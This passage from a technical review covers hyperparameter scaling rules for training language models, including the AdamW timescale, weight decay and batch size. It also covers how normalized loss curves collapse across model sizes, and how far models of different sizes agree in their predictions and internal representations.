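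A wrong τ raises the loss only slightly. At 63 and 1,008 sequences, the default τ is off by a factor of about four, and correcting λ lowers the loss by only 0.6% and 0.3%, respectively. Runs with similar τ can also have different losses. With the best λ, the runs at 252 and 1,008 sequences have about the same τ, but their losses differ by 1%.

Tuning λ gave a lower loss than tuning η at six of eight batch sizes. Several of these differences are close to the variation between random seeds, which had a standard deviation below 0.003 in a smaller model. The advantage is clearest at the largest batches, where a learning rate high enough to restore τ would make training unstable, but λ can still be raised. η and λ are therefore not interchangeable in practice, even though they enter τ symmetrically.

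The rule that λ grows in proportion to B fails above the critical batch size, where larger batches no longer carry proportionally more information. Bergsma and colleagues also measured the critical batch size, defined as the batch size at which training needs twice the minimum data. It grew as D^0.46, and one curve fitted models of different sizes. When they plotted it against the loss instead, models of different sizes fell on separate lines. This is evidence that the amount of data sets the critical batch size, a question the previous section left open. For the 12 billion tokens in the table, their formula gives a critical batch size of about 2,100 sequences, just above the range in which the best τ was stable.

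### Rules from stochastic differential equations

Mlodozeniec and colleagues derived rules for η and λ by treating training as a continuous random process. When the batch size changes, the square-root rule for Adam preserves a weight's average movement over the run and the variance of its random movement. With weight decay, the total decay T × η × λ must also be preserved. When the batch size grows fourfold, T falls to a quarter and η doubles, so λ must double to keep the total decay constant. The total decay equals 1/τ, so τ also stays the same. In their experiments, the best η and λ transferred across batch sizes with these adjustments and shifted without them.

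The power-law recipe changes λ in proportion to B and keeps η fixed, while this one changes both in proportion to √B. Both give the same timescale τ, so keeping τ constant does not determine how to divide the change between η and λ.

For longer runs, Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose keeping all three totals tied to a process of constant duration and reducing only its noise. The simplest way is to use larger batches for the same number of steps, with η and λ unchanged. To keep the original batch size, a developer can then apply the batch rule in reverse. If the data and the number of steps grow by a factor of κ, both η and λ fall by a factor of √κ, and η × λ × T stays constant. The full recipe also lengthens Adam's running averages in proportion to the number of steps.

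These rules assume a schedule of constant shape, which may not be ideal. In a separate test, the team compared 4,842 ways of lowering the learning rate on a model with 121 million parameters, using five run lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one.

### A rule from convex optimization

Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, arrive at the same scaling with T by a different argument. For a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), theory gives an upper bound on the remaining error after T steps. In simplified form, the bound is

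R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2,

where R is the distance from the starting point to the minimum and G is the largest gradient. The first term falls as η rises and the second grows, so the best learning rate is R/(G√T). Weight decay adds an error proportional to λ, which stays as small as the rest if λ also falls as 1/√T. With both settings proportional to 1/√T, the product η × λ × T is constant, and so is τ.

This derivation supports the rule for η better than the one for λ. The bound requires only that λ fall at least as fast as 1/√T, so a weight decay of zero would satisfy it. It therefore gives an upper limit on λ but does not show that a constant τ is best. Neural networks also have non-convex losses, although Bu and colleagues cite evidence that convex theory describes the networks' loss curves well.

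Practitioners use several methods to keep τ constant in large-scale training. *Universal scaling law* compares these methods for model families with a constant number of tokens per parameter. In *Scaling with Collapse*, η falls as T^(−1/3) and λ as T^(−2/3). The first exponent follows from muP if the aspect ratio and batch size are constant, because the width then grows as the cube root of the number of parameters, and T grows in proportion to that number. Bu and colleagues use T^(−1/2) for both η and λ. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters, belongs to a family in which η falls as T^(−0.573) and λ as about T^(−0.427).

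### Where the rules conflict

All these rules agree with the power law when tokens per parameter are constant, since the power law then gives the same best τ at every model size. The conflict appears when a developer trains the same model for longer. The table shows what each rule gives for 16 times as much data at a constant batch size.

| Rule | Learning rate η | Weight decay λ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
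| Constant τ, adjusting only λ (Wang and Aitchison) | unchanged | ÷ 16 | unchanged |
| Stochastic differential equation (Mlodozeniec and colleagues) | ÷ 4 | ÷ 4 | unchanged |
| Power law in tokens per parameter (*Power Lines*) | unchanged | ÷ 3.7 | ÷ 4.3 |

The convex rule also divides both η and λ by four, but Bu and colleagues apply it only at constant tokens per parameter. The rules in the last two rows of the table give nearly the same λ, but only one of them also lowers η.

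Experiments that vary only η don't settle this. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues made runs κ times longer at a constant batch size, with everything else unchanged, the best η fell roughly as 1/√κ. Because T grew by a factor of κ, the best τ also fell roughly as 1/√κ, which is close to the power law. But when they added data by enlarging the batches and kept the number of steps constant, the best η hardly changed. The best τ therefore stayed about the same even though tokens per parameter had risen, which contradicts the power law. Changing η also changes the size of the updates relative to the initial weights, so the best η need not be the one that gives the best τ.

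A direct test would vary η and λ together for one model at several run lengths. In most of their experiments, Bergsma and colleagues varied λ and kept η at its muP value. They note that searching all combinations was not feasible at their scale, so better pairs of settings may exist.

### Transfer from 50 million parameters

Mlodozeniec and colleagues ran the largest test of these rules, combined with those for width and depth, in the transfer described earlier from a 50-million-parameter model to about 600 times the compute. They trained the small model on 1.6 billion tokens. They used 2,048 random trials to choose one value of each setting for all components to share, then up to 5,000 more to search for separate values for each kind of component. The second search covered 79 hyperparameters and took 6,730 GPU-hours.

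One target run, which they describe in detail, trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens, using about 420 times the compute of the small run. The team did not repeat the search at that size, so the result shows that the transferred settings work well, but not that they are optimal. In a separate test, a learning rate tuned on a model with 58 million parameters was slightly worse for a model with 483 million than one tuned on a model with 136 million or more.

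The transfer does little to settle the dispute over τ. The small model had 33 tokens per parameter and the larger one 20, so the power law would raise τ by only about 30%, while the rules of Mlodozeniec and colleagues keep it constant. In the batch-size experiments above, a fourfold error in τ raised the loss by less than 1%.

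## Loss curves when several ratios are held fixed across model sizes

Most of the experiments described so far changed one ratio at a time. A stricter test of similarity is to hold several ratios fixed as the model grows and compare the full loss curves. Three groups did this in 2025 and 2026 for language models and other networks, and found that small and large models progressed at nearly the same relative pace. The strength of this evidence depends on how the groups rescaled the curves before comparing them.

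### The normalized loss curve

Larger models train for more steps and reach lower losses, so their raw loss curves don't coincide with those of smaller models. Researchers therefore rescale both axes. The horizontal axis becomes the fraction x of the run completed, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis becomes

normalized loss = (loss at x − offset)/(final loss − offset).

The offset is often an estimate of the irreducible loss, which no model can remove. The table gives an invented example with an irreducible loss of 1.8.

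| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss halfway through the run | 3.30 | 2.55 |
| Final loss | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| Normalized loss halfway, offset 1.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Normalized loss halfway, offset 0 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

With an offset of 1.8, both models' reducible loss is 25% above its final value halfway through the run. If normalized curves from models of different sizes coincide throughout the run, researchers say they collapse. The term comes from statistical physics, where measurements on systems of different sizes often fall on one curve after rescaling.

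### Collapse in small transformers

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters. They trained some to predict the next pixel of small greyscale images and others to predict moves in recorded chess games. All the models had three layers, with widths from 768 to 2,048. The team set the learning rates by the muP rules and used Adam without weight decay.

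To decide how long to train each model, they first trained every size at a constant learning rate with five random seeds, which determine the initial weights and sometimes the order of the data. They then found which size had the lowest average loss at each amount of compute and fitted the best number of tokens D as a power of the parameter count, N^g. For chess, g was 1.02.

They used the collapse deviation to measure how closely the curves agree. At each point x, it is the standard deviation of the normalized loss over all sizes and seeds, divided by the mean. For comparison, they calculated a noise floor, which is the relative spread of the reducible loss across runs of a single model size with different seeds.

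With a constant learning rate, the collapse deviation was about as large as the noise floor for most of the run, so models of different sizes differed little more than repeated runs of the same model. When the schedule decayed the learning rate to zero, the deviation dropped below the noise floor, in some cases for the last half of the run. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse. They found it with every schedule they tried that ended at zero, although each schedule produced a curve of a different shape.

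Collapse failed when they scaled the settings badly. In one test, they trained seven-layer attention-free networks on an artificial function, using the same learning rate at every width instead of following muP. The normalized curves separated even among the smaller networks, whose final losses were almost the same with either rule. In the chess models, they raised g from 1.02 to 1.2. Final losses became only slightly worse for the compute used, but the curves of larger models shifted clearly downward.

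These experiments changed only the width. Qiu and colleagues also varied the depth in a test on chess, where they scaled each block's output in proportion to 1/L, with L the number of layers. The curves still agreed fairly well but shifted slightly with depth, and the team could not tell whether this was only because the models were small.

### Why the spread can be smaller than seed noise

In supercollapse, loss curves from models of different sizes agree better than curves from copies of the same model. This seems surprising, but it happens because each curve is divided by its own final loss. A run that is 1% above average shortly before the end will probably finish about 1% above average too, and the division removes this shared error.

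Suppose the reducible loss has a random relative error of 1% both at some point x and at the end of the run, and the two errors have a correlation of r. Dividing the loss at x by the run's own final loss leaves the difference between the errors, which has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2r) percent, or 0.45% for r = 0.9 and 1% for r = 0.5. If the average curves do not depend on size, the deviation is below the 1% noise floor whenever the correlation exceeds one half. Dividing instead by the average final loss of all runs of that size would leave the full 1% error.

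A falling learning rate raises the correlation because the last steps are small and add little new noise. By the approximation that Qiu and colleagues derive, the collapse deviation near the end is proportional to

√(current learning rate × share of the summed learning rate still to come).

With 10% of the run remaining, a constant learning rate gives √(1 × 0.1), or 0.32. A linear decay to zero gives √(0.1 × 0.01), or 0.03, because both factors are smaller. The measured deviations followed this pattern for many schedules.

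Supercollapse is thus partly a result of the normalization. It still helps in comparing model sizes, because it cancels noise that would hide small differences. But it does not allow the final loss of a new run to be predicted more precisely than the noise floor.

### How model size cancels

The loss formula from the section on tokens per parameter explains why the average curves agree. At a constant learning rate, stopping a run early is the same as having planned a shorter one. After a fraction x of the run, the loss should therefore be

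loss = E + A/N^a + B/(xD)^b,

where E is the irreducible loss and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. The best number of tokens D grows as N^(a/b), so let D = k × N^g with g = a/b. Then D^b equals k^b × N^a, and the reducible loss becomes

loss − E = [A + B/(kx)^b]/N^a.

At the end of the run, x is 1. Dividing by this final value cancels N^a and leaves

normalized loss = [A + B/(kx)^b]/(A + B/k^b),

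which does not contain the model size. The cancellation works for any constant k, including one far from the compute-optimal value. It requires only that both terms of the reducible loss shrink at the same rate as the model grows.

The first equation also resembles the friction law of a pipe. For finished runs, it can be written as

N^a × (loss − E) = A + B/(D/N^g)^b.

The left side is a rescaled loss and the right side depends only on D/N^g. This is Barenblatt's second kind of similarity, where the exponent must be measured. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) applies the same idea to a theoretical model, plotting losses for many combinations of N and D as one function of a rescaled ratio.

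The quantity to hold fixed is therefore D/N^g, which equals tokens per parameter only if g = 1. The data may not be precise enough to distinguish D/N^g from D/N. The refitted Chinchilla exponents give g = 0.95, and holding D/N^0.95 fixed changes D/N by only 19% between 111 million and 3.3 billion parameters. If a and b are both about 0.35, a 19% change in D/N shifts the normalized reducible loss by less than 1% a quarter of the way through the run. Collapse at constant tokens per parameter is therefore good evidence that g is near 1, but not that it is exactly 1.

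Larger errors in g have an effect like the one in the chess experiment. Over an eightfold range of sizes, raising g from 1.02 to 1.2 gives the largest model 45% more data relative to the smallest. With both exponents at 0.35 again, this lowers the normalized loss a quarter of the way through the run by 1.6%, but raises the reducible loss at fixed compute by only 0.2%. The final loss is at a minimum with respect to D/N, so a small error changes it in proportion to the square of the error, whereas the shape of the curve changes in direct proportion to the error. Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the g that gives the tightest collapse.

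The formula also describes how extra data changes the curve's shape. With a = b = 0.35 and a compute-optimal ratio of 20, it gives these values for the normalized reducible loss.

| Fraction of run completed | 20 tokens per parameter | 80 | 234 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 1.47 | 1.37 |
| 0.25 | 1.31 | 1.24 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The curve changes shape in the same way as in the 610-million-parameter runs of the previous section, so families with different ratios have different common curves.

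### The effect of the learning-rate schedule

Real training runs lower the learning rate, and the simple sum of power laws then no longer fits the loss curve. Qiu and colleagues explain why the curves still collapse by estimating how much of the loss comes from gradient noise. In the earlier example of a single weight, noise makes the weight fluctuate around the minimum and adds ηV/(4B) to the loss, where η is the learning rate, V the variance of single-example gradients and B the batch size. For a whole network, the estimate is a quarter of the learning rate times the total variance of the batch gradient after Adam rescales it. Lowering the learning rate removes part of this extra loss.

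They used this estimate to predict the loss under several schedules from runs at a constant learning rate. The predictions fitted well across model sizes and run lengths. They needed only one fitted coefficient, which was 0.21 for the image transformers and 0.26 for the networks without attention, both close to the theoretical 0.25. The gradient variance divided by the reducible loss also followed nearly the same course over the run at every model size. A change of schedule therefore multiplies every model's reducible loss by about the same factor at each x, so curves that collapsed before the change still collapse after it.

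The theory does not fully explain the results. With cross-entropy, the gradient variance should depend on the total loss, including the irreducible part, so it is unclear why using the reducible part alone worked. Adding a second term from the derivation sometimes made the predictions worse.

### Language models from 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters

Qiu and colleagues used no weight decay and kept the batch size constant within each task. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma and colleagues tested whether collapse also occurs when width, depth, batch size, learning rate and weight decay all change together, as they do in practice. Their models had 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, and the largest used about 1,000 times as much compute as the smallest. The normalized loss curves nearly coincided when all the models had 20 tokens per parameter, the same schedule and roughly the same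 AdamW timescale τ. The ratio of width to depth did not have to match, since it was 77 in the smallest model and 32 in the largest.

The four Llama 2 models differ in both tokens per parameter and τ, and their normalized loss curves do not collapse onto one another. In each pair with the same τ, the model with more tokens per parameter has the lower curve, as expected from the table above.

Bergsma and colleagues then trained a new family, Celerity, with five sizes from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They trained each size separately at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. Within each of these three groups, they held almost all the candidate quantities fixed or scaled them by a rule:

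| Candidate | Treatment in Celerity |
|---|---|
| Learning rate relative to width and depth | CompleteP rules |
| Width divided by depth | 49 to 53 |
| Tokens per parameter | constant within each group |
| Batch size | proportional to about √D, as the critical batch size roughly is |
| AdamW timescale τ | constant within each group, from the power law in tokens per parameter |

The curves agreed closely at 80 tokens per parameter. The held-out loss curves for four model sizes also collapsed onto one another at this ratio. At 20 tokens per parameter, the curves differed slightly early in the run, which Bergsma and colleagues attribute to warmup. Warmup lasted 10% of the tokens or 375 million tokens, whichever was less. That is 7% of the run for the smallest model and 0.5% for the largest, so the schedules did not have quite the same shape.

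At 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models' curves separated late in training. Their loss on the training text fell more than projected, but their loss on held-out text stayed close to the projection. So models with the same ratios did not fit their training data equally well. Repeated passages could have this effect, but the experiment did not establish the cause.

### A fault in the 1.8-billion-parameter run

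The Celerity team also used collapse to find a fault during the first run of the 1.8-billion-parameter model at 234 tokens per parameter. The smoothed loss began to rise visibly only after 90% of the run, but the normalized curve had begun to depart from that of the 500-million-parameter model at about 60%, about 127 billion tokens earlier.

The team could not normalize the loss curve by its final value as usual, because the run was unfinished. They divided it by the number that best aligned it with the smaller model's curve between 25% and 50% of training, then watched for later deviations.

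The deviation began when they restarted the job on a different allocation of processors, and this timing led them to the cause. They repeated part of the run with different batch sizes and traced the deviation to a numerical error in the loss code, which occurred only when the code processed certain numbers of examples at once. After they fixed the error and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, the curve followed the reference closely.

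The same alignment can be used to predict the final loss of an unfinished run. Bergsma and colleagues fitted a formula for the normalized curve to runs of the 111-million-parameter model, with τ, tokens per parameter and the schedule as inputs. They used it to choose the weight decay for two larger models. They could stop runs after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and after 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter model, and still choose a setting almost as good as the best. Picking the run with the lowest loss so far worked at first for the larger model but failed for the smaller one. The prediction was much less accurate for a run with a very large batch size, where the loss was noisy for the first 60% of training.

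### Predicting a larger model's loss curve

A normalized curve gives only the relative course of the loss. To predict actual values, Bu and colleagues combine it with an ordinary scaling law for the final loss in *Universal scaling law*. If F(x) is the common normalized curve, then

loss at x = offset + F(x) × (predicted final loss − offset).

For example, if the offset is 1.0, the predicted final loss is 2.5, and F is 1.2 halfway through the run, the predicted loss at that point is 2.8.

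They also add a second offset, in time, counting each run's steps from a fixed number of steps after the real start, because their convex theory describes training well only after an initial period. They choose both offsets to make the normalized curves agree as closely as possible. Each run's intermediate losses then help to estimate the scaling law, because the formula implies that the loss at each fixed x falls towards a floor specific to that x, with the same power of compute for every x.

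The main test used mixture-of-experts language models trained with a variant of Muon. Bu and colleagues used runs of models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters to predict the whole loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model. The prediction was within 0.5% of the measured loss throughout, with an average error of 0.16%.

This is stronger evidence than agreement among curves the researchers had already seen, because the larger run was not used in the fit. But the extrapolation is short. At constant tokens per parameter, compute grows as the square of model size, so the 7-billion-parameter model used only about 2.8 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. With the fitted exponent of 0.091, that increase in compute lowers the reducible loss by about 9%.

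A second test covers a much larger range, using the family of MAI-Base-2, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Microsoft model from the previous section. All models in the family were trained at 625 tokens per active parameter, with the same τ, width-to-depth ratio and number of data repetitions. The smaller models have an estimated 0.7 billion to 7 billion active parameters, and predicting the largest model from them required extrapolating by a factor of about 130 in compute. The average error was 0.34%, and the largest was 0.68%.

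The fit behind this prediction included the first 3 of the large model's 95 checkpoints, and Bu and colleagues took the final loss from a scaling law that Microsoft had published. The test therefore mainly concerns the shape of the curve rather than its level.

### Other optimizers, architectures and measurements

Bu and colleagues found a common loss curve with both AdamW and Muon, in dense models and in mixtures of experts. For models of 0.8 billion to 4 billion parameters, the curves agreed even when the aspect ratio (width divided by depth) varied from 32 to 320. The shape of the loss curve seems to depend much less on the aspect ratio than on tokens per parameter, τ and the learning-rate schedule. Bu and colleagues still recommend keeping the aspect ratio fixed.

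In their mixtures of experts, the total number of parameters outside the embedding and output layers was always about four times the active number. Holding tokens per total parameter fixed therefore also fixes tokens per active parameter, so these experiments cannot show which of the two matters. Bergsma and colleagues varied this ratio in a small model by replacing each feedforward block with up to 32 experts and sending each token to one of them. With more experts, each saw fewer tokens, and the curves became slightly less steep early in training, as they would with fewer tokens per parameter. Bu and colleagues describe the collapse in that experiment as weak.

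*Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that loss curves also collapse for text-to-image models of 60 million to 2 billion parameters. The compute-optimal ratio for these models was about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual figure for language models. The value at which to hold a ratio fixed may therefore have to be found separately for each kind of data.

Bu and colleagues extended the method from loss to benchmark scores. For a multiple-choice test such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, they first converted accuracy a into ln[(a − c)/(1 − a)], where c is a minimum accuracy. This stretches the scale near its two ends. After normalization, models of different sizes improved along nearly the same curve. The same was true of models trained on both text and images, with a few exceptions on individual tests. The models still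 reach different final scores, which have to be predicted with a separate scaling law for each benchmark.

The sizes of the weights also followed common curves. For these, Bu and colleagues subtracted the initial value instead of a fitted offset. At the end of training, the total size of all the weights and the size of the hidden-layer weights closely followed power laws, but the size of the weights in the router, which assigns tokens to experts, did not. The curves also had quite different shapes in different parts of the network.

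### What the normalization builds in

Some of the agreement is guaranteed, because every normalized curve equals 1 at the end of the run, which makes the collapse deviation there exactly zero. Qiu and colleagues also prove that if the best attainable reducible loss is a power of compute, the curves of compute-optimal models must have the same slope at the end, though the proof does not cover schedules that reach a learning rate of zero. Agreement near the end therefore adds little evidence beyond an ordinary scaling law, and the middle of the run is a better test.

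The normalized loss curves cannot match at the start of training. An untrained language model gives every token about the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens its loss is about 10.8 at any model size. The curves start at different points because this loss is divided by a different final loss for each model. Measuring from a later point in training removes some of this early mismatch.

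The choice of offset matters as well, and the three groups chose differently.

| Study | Loss offset | Start of the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | estimated irreducible loss | first step |
| Bergsma and colleagues | zero | first step |
| Bu and colleagues | fitted to the curves | fitted to the curves |

These choices conflict. In the formula above, model size cancels only if the subtracted offset is exactly the irreducible loss, and Qiu and colleagues found that the curves no longer collapsed when the offset was far from this value. But Bergsma and colleagues consistently got the best agreement by subtracting nothing.

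The discrepancy should be large. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues and 20 tokens per parameter, the loss after a quarter of the run should be 1.16 times the final loss for a model with 111 million parameters and 1.07 times for one with 3.3 billion. These figures assume a constant learning rate, and a falling one would change them. The cancellation argument therefore does not explain the collapse that Bergsma and colleagues measured, although they use it to do so. They leave the reason to future work.

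Fitted offsets are a different concern because they are chosen to make the curves agree. In one set of runs, adding the time offset reduced the typical distance between individual normalized curves and their average from about 0.026 to 0.002. All runs in a set share the same two offsets, which limits how closely they can be fitted to individual curves, and the prediction for the 7-billion-parameter model tests them on new data. When Bu and colleagues repeated that prediction with the offsets of Qiu and colleagues, the average error rose from 0.16% to 1.06%. With a fitted loss offset but no time offset, it was 0.71%. They attribute this last method to Bergsma and colleagues, who used a loss offset of zero.

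The fit is looser on data from other teams. Bu and colleagues analysed DataDecide, a public collection of models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, all trained at 100 tokens per parameter. For models trained on one of its 25 data sets, the average error was between 0.3% and 1.3%, depending on the validation text, but the largest errors were between 3.5% and 6.9%. They measured these errors on the same runs they used to fit the curve, so predictions for new runs could be worse. For their recipe, Bu and colleagues recommend at least 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or 1 billion at 100. The loss curves of Qiu and colleagues' models collapsed onto one another at much smaller sizes, so the minimum probably depends on the task and the training setup.

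The horizontal axis can be the fraction of training steps completed or the fraction of tokens processed, and these differ if the batch size changes during a run. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) reports a common curve with either definition, but the two definitions give different curves.

### Collapse at poor settings

Bergsma and colleagues describe collapse as a signature of compute-efficient training. If this means that collapse implies good settings, experiments by Bu and colleagues contradict it. They set both the learning rate η and the weight decay λ to c/√T, where c is a constant and T is the number of steps, and trained models of several sizes with four values of c. This makes ηλT equal to c², so each value of c corresponds to a fixed τ of 1/c². The last column gives the typical distance of the normalized curves from their average, calculated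 from the published mean squares.

| c | τ | Typical distance from the average curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 2 (lowest loss) | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.003 |

The curves collapsed at all four settings, although τ varied by a factor of 100. The best setting was τ = 0.25, close to the 0.22 that the power law in *Power Lines* gives for 20 tokens per parameter. It also had the tightest collapse, so the tightness may give some indication of how well a setting is tuned. But four settings are too few to establish this, and the differences between them are much smaller than the effect of adding the time offset.

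This result fits the theory better than the stronger claim does. The cancellation argument works for any constant multiple of the best amount of data, and the argument about noise requires only that τ be the same at every size. The loss curves of a model family can therefore collapse at 234 tokens per parameter or with a badly chosen weight decay. Collapse is evidence that the settings scale consistently with size, but a developer still has to compare final losses to find out whether the settings are good.

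Theory does not guarantee that loss curves from different model sizes collapse onto one curve whenever the settings scale consistently. The convex formula of Bu and colleagues gives a common curve only if a particular combination of the gradient size, the distance from the starting point to the minimum and the logarithm of model size is about the same for all models in the family. They state this condition as an assumption, and it does not follow from convexity.

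Collapse is also weak evidence that two models learned from similar text or acquired similar knowledge. Bergsma and colleagues compared Celerity with their earlier models, which had a different vocabulary, data mixture, context length and type of hidden unit. At 20 tokens per parameter and similar τ, the normalized curves still roughly matched.

Choosing the exponent that gives the tightest collapse, as Qiu and colleagues suggest for g, can also produce a value that differs from the one measured independently. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) tested how the choice of exponent affects a different kind of collapse, in which learning curves are rescaled using exponents measured from text. Changing an exponent within its margin of error made little visible difference, and for Llama models the curves looked closer together with a value outside that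 margin.

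## Whether models with matched ratios are alike beyond their loss

A language model's loss is an average over many predictions, so models of different sizes can share one normalized loss curve and still differ in other ways. They may predict different tokens well, represent the same input differently in their hidden layers, or respond differently to instructions. A developer who wants to use a small model to judge whether a large one will be safe needs the two to behave alike, and there is less evidence for that than for agreement in token predictions or representations.

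Models in a matched family cannot all make exactly the same predictions, because the larger ones reach lower losses. In the invented example of the previous section, the small model finished at a loss of 3.00 and the large one at 2.40. The geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token is therefore about 5% for the small model and 9% for the large one. Experimenters must then choose whether to compare models after the same amount of data, at the same loss, or after the same fraction of the run.

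Many comparisons train models of different sizes on the same amount of data, so the models differ in tokens per parameter. EleutherAI trained every model in Pythia, an open family that researchers often use to compare sizes, on about 300 billion tokens. That is about 4,300 tokens per parameter for the model with 70 million parameters and 25 for the one with 12 billion. A difference between two Pythia models could come from their size or from this ratio.

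### Predictions of narrow and wide networks

Early in training, networks of different widths can produce nearly the same outputs for individual inputs. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained image classifiers and transformers of many widths under muP. They recorded the loss and the logit of the correct answer (the raw score from which the network calculates a probability) for fixed test inputs. As width grew, the logits for individual pictures and words approached those of the widest network.

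The width at which networks began to behave like much wider ones depended on the task.

| Data | Length of training | Width needed for near agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small pictures) | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | four passes, with altered copies | about 512 |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | one pass | about 4,000 |

Large language models are often at least this wide. But the networks agreed throughout training only on the easy images. On ImageNet and text, narrow networks matched the wide ones for a while and then fell behind, the narrowest first. The width needed for agreement therefore grows with the length of training.

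Vyas and colleagues compared networks after the same number of steps. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so a network twice as wide had seen only about a quarter as many tokens per parameter. At a matched ratio, agreement on individual predictions probably would not last to the end of a compute-optimal run, because model size clearly matters by then. In the Chinchilla loss formula with refitted exponents, the term for limited data, which does not depend on the number of parameters, is about five times the parameter term after 1% of such a run, but the two are nearly equal at the end.

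Vyas and colleagues separated two reasons why narrow networks differ from wide ones. The first is that predictions vary with the random initial weights. This variance is inversely proportional to width, and averaging the outputs of many networks removes it. The second is a systematic error, which they call the bias of narrower width. Suppose very wide networks give the correct answer a logit of 5.0, while narrow ones give it 4.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between seeds. Averaging 100 narrow networks reduces the random error to 0.03 but leaves the gap of 1.0.

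In their experiments, the bias in narrow networks was much larger than the random part, and the bias was larger on harder tasks. A single wide network outperformed an average of many narrow ones. Retraining a small model with different seeds therefore measures how much chance affects its predictions, but not how a larger model would differ.

Repeated data made the agreement worse. When the team trained for many passes over 200,000 pictures, the loss on the training pictures did not converge as the width grew, even in the widest networks, but the differences on test pictures shrank towards zero.

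### Agreement between internal representations

A network's representation is the pattern of vectors that a hidden layer produces from its inputs. Vyas and colleagues compared representations by looking at the distribution of values in a layer, the attention patterns of transformers, and kernels, which record how similarly a layer responds to each pair of inputs. All three became more alike as the networks got wider. The neural tangent parameterization, in which hidden layers hardly learn, did not produce the same consistency.

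In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the much broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The evidence depends on how one measures agreement. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the kernels of two networks over a whole set of inputs. Another, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the ten inputs closest to a given one in each network and counts how many appear in both lists.

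*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that CKA gives higher scores to larger networks even when their representations are unrelated. The score expected by chance grows with the ratio of width to the number of inputs. Depth also distorts the comparison, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

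Their correction first shuffles one network's inputs, so that its response to a picture is paired with the other network's response to an unrelated caption. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores expected by chance. They then rescale the scores so that the 95th percentile of the chance scores becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1.

| | Two narrow networks | Two wide networks |
|---|---|---|
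| Raw score | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 95th percentile after shuffling | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Corrected score | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with size. For mutual nearest neighbours, where the chance level is about 1%, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Better models were more alike in which inputs they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them.

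This could mean that networks converge only in small neighbourhoods. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that the two measures also differ in exactness, because nearest neighbours depend only on which inputs are related, while CKA depends on numerical similarities. To separate this difference from the difference in scale, they linked all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest possible total length, and counted the links that two models shared. This measure covers the whole data set but leaves out the lengths of the links. It too increased with the models' ability after correction.

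They then gave less weight to a shared neighbour or link if the two models disagreed about its length. A 1% difference in length reduced the weight by 1% at the most tolerant of three settings, by 63% at the middle one, and almost to zero at the strictest. The trend with ability weakened as the requirement became stricter, for both neighbourhoods and the spanning tree. The trend's failure at the strictest setting is unsurprising, since few measurements on real networks would agree to a hundredth of a percent. But the pattern supports the view that relations between inputs converge more than distances do.

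Neither study matched training recipes. The language models in the first came from three families and the vision models from five, with different data and objectives. The results therefore concern a general tendency of capable networks. Matching tokens per parameter or the AdamW timescale might strengthen that tendency or might make no difference. The results also weaken one part of the evidence from muP networks, because Vyas and colleagues used CKA to compare kernels across widths. The agreement they found in logits does not depend on CKA.

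### Abrupt learning behind a smooth average

The average loss of a language model falls smoothly, but the loss on a single token in its context often does not. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the losses of individual validation tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A token's loss typically stayed high for a long time, dropped within a short interval and then levelled off. They fitted each one with an S-shaped curve,

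loss at step t = final level + drop/(1 + e^(r(t − c))),

where c is the token's learning time, the middle of the drop, and r sets how steep the drop is.

Many such steps can add up to a smooth power law. Suppose each token's loss falls from 1 to 0 all at once, and the share of tokens that the model has not yet learned after t training steps is t^(−0.3). The model then learns 19% of the remaining tokens each time the training time doubles. The average loss is t^(−0.3), although no single token's loss follows a power law. The losses of real tokens do not fall quite so suddenly, but Wang and colleagues found that the drops had a similar shape whether they came early or late. The distribution of learning times and one common shape for the drops were enough to reproduce the rate at which the average loss fell.

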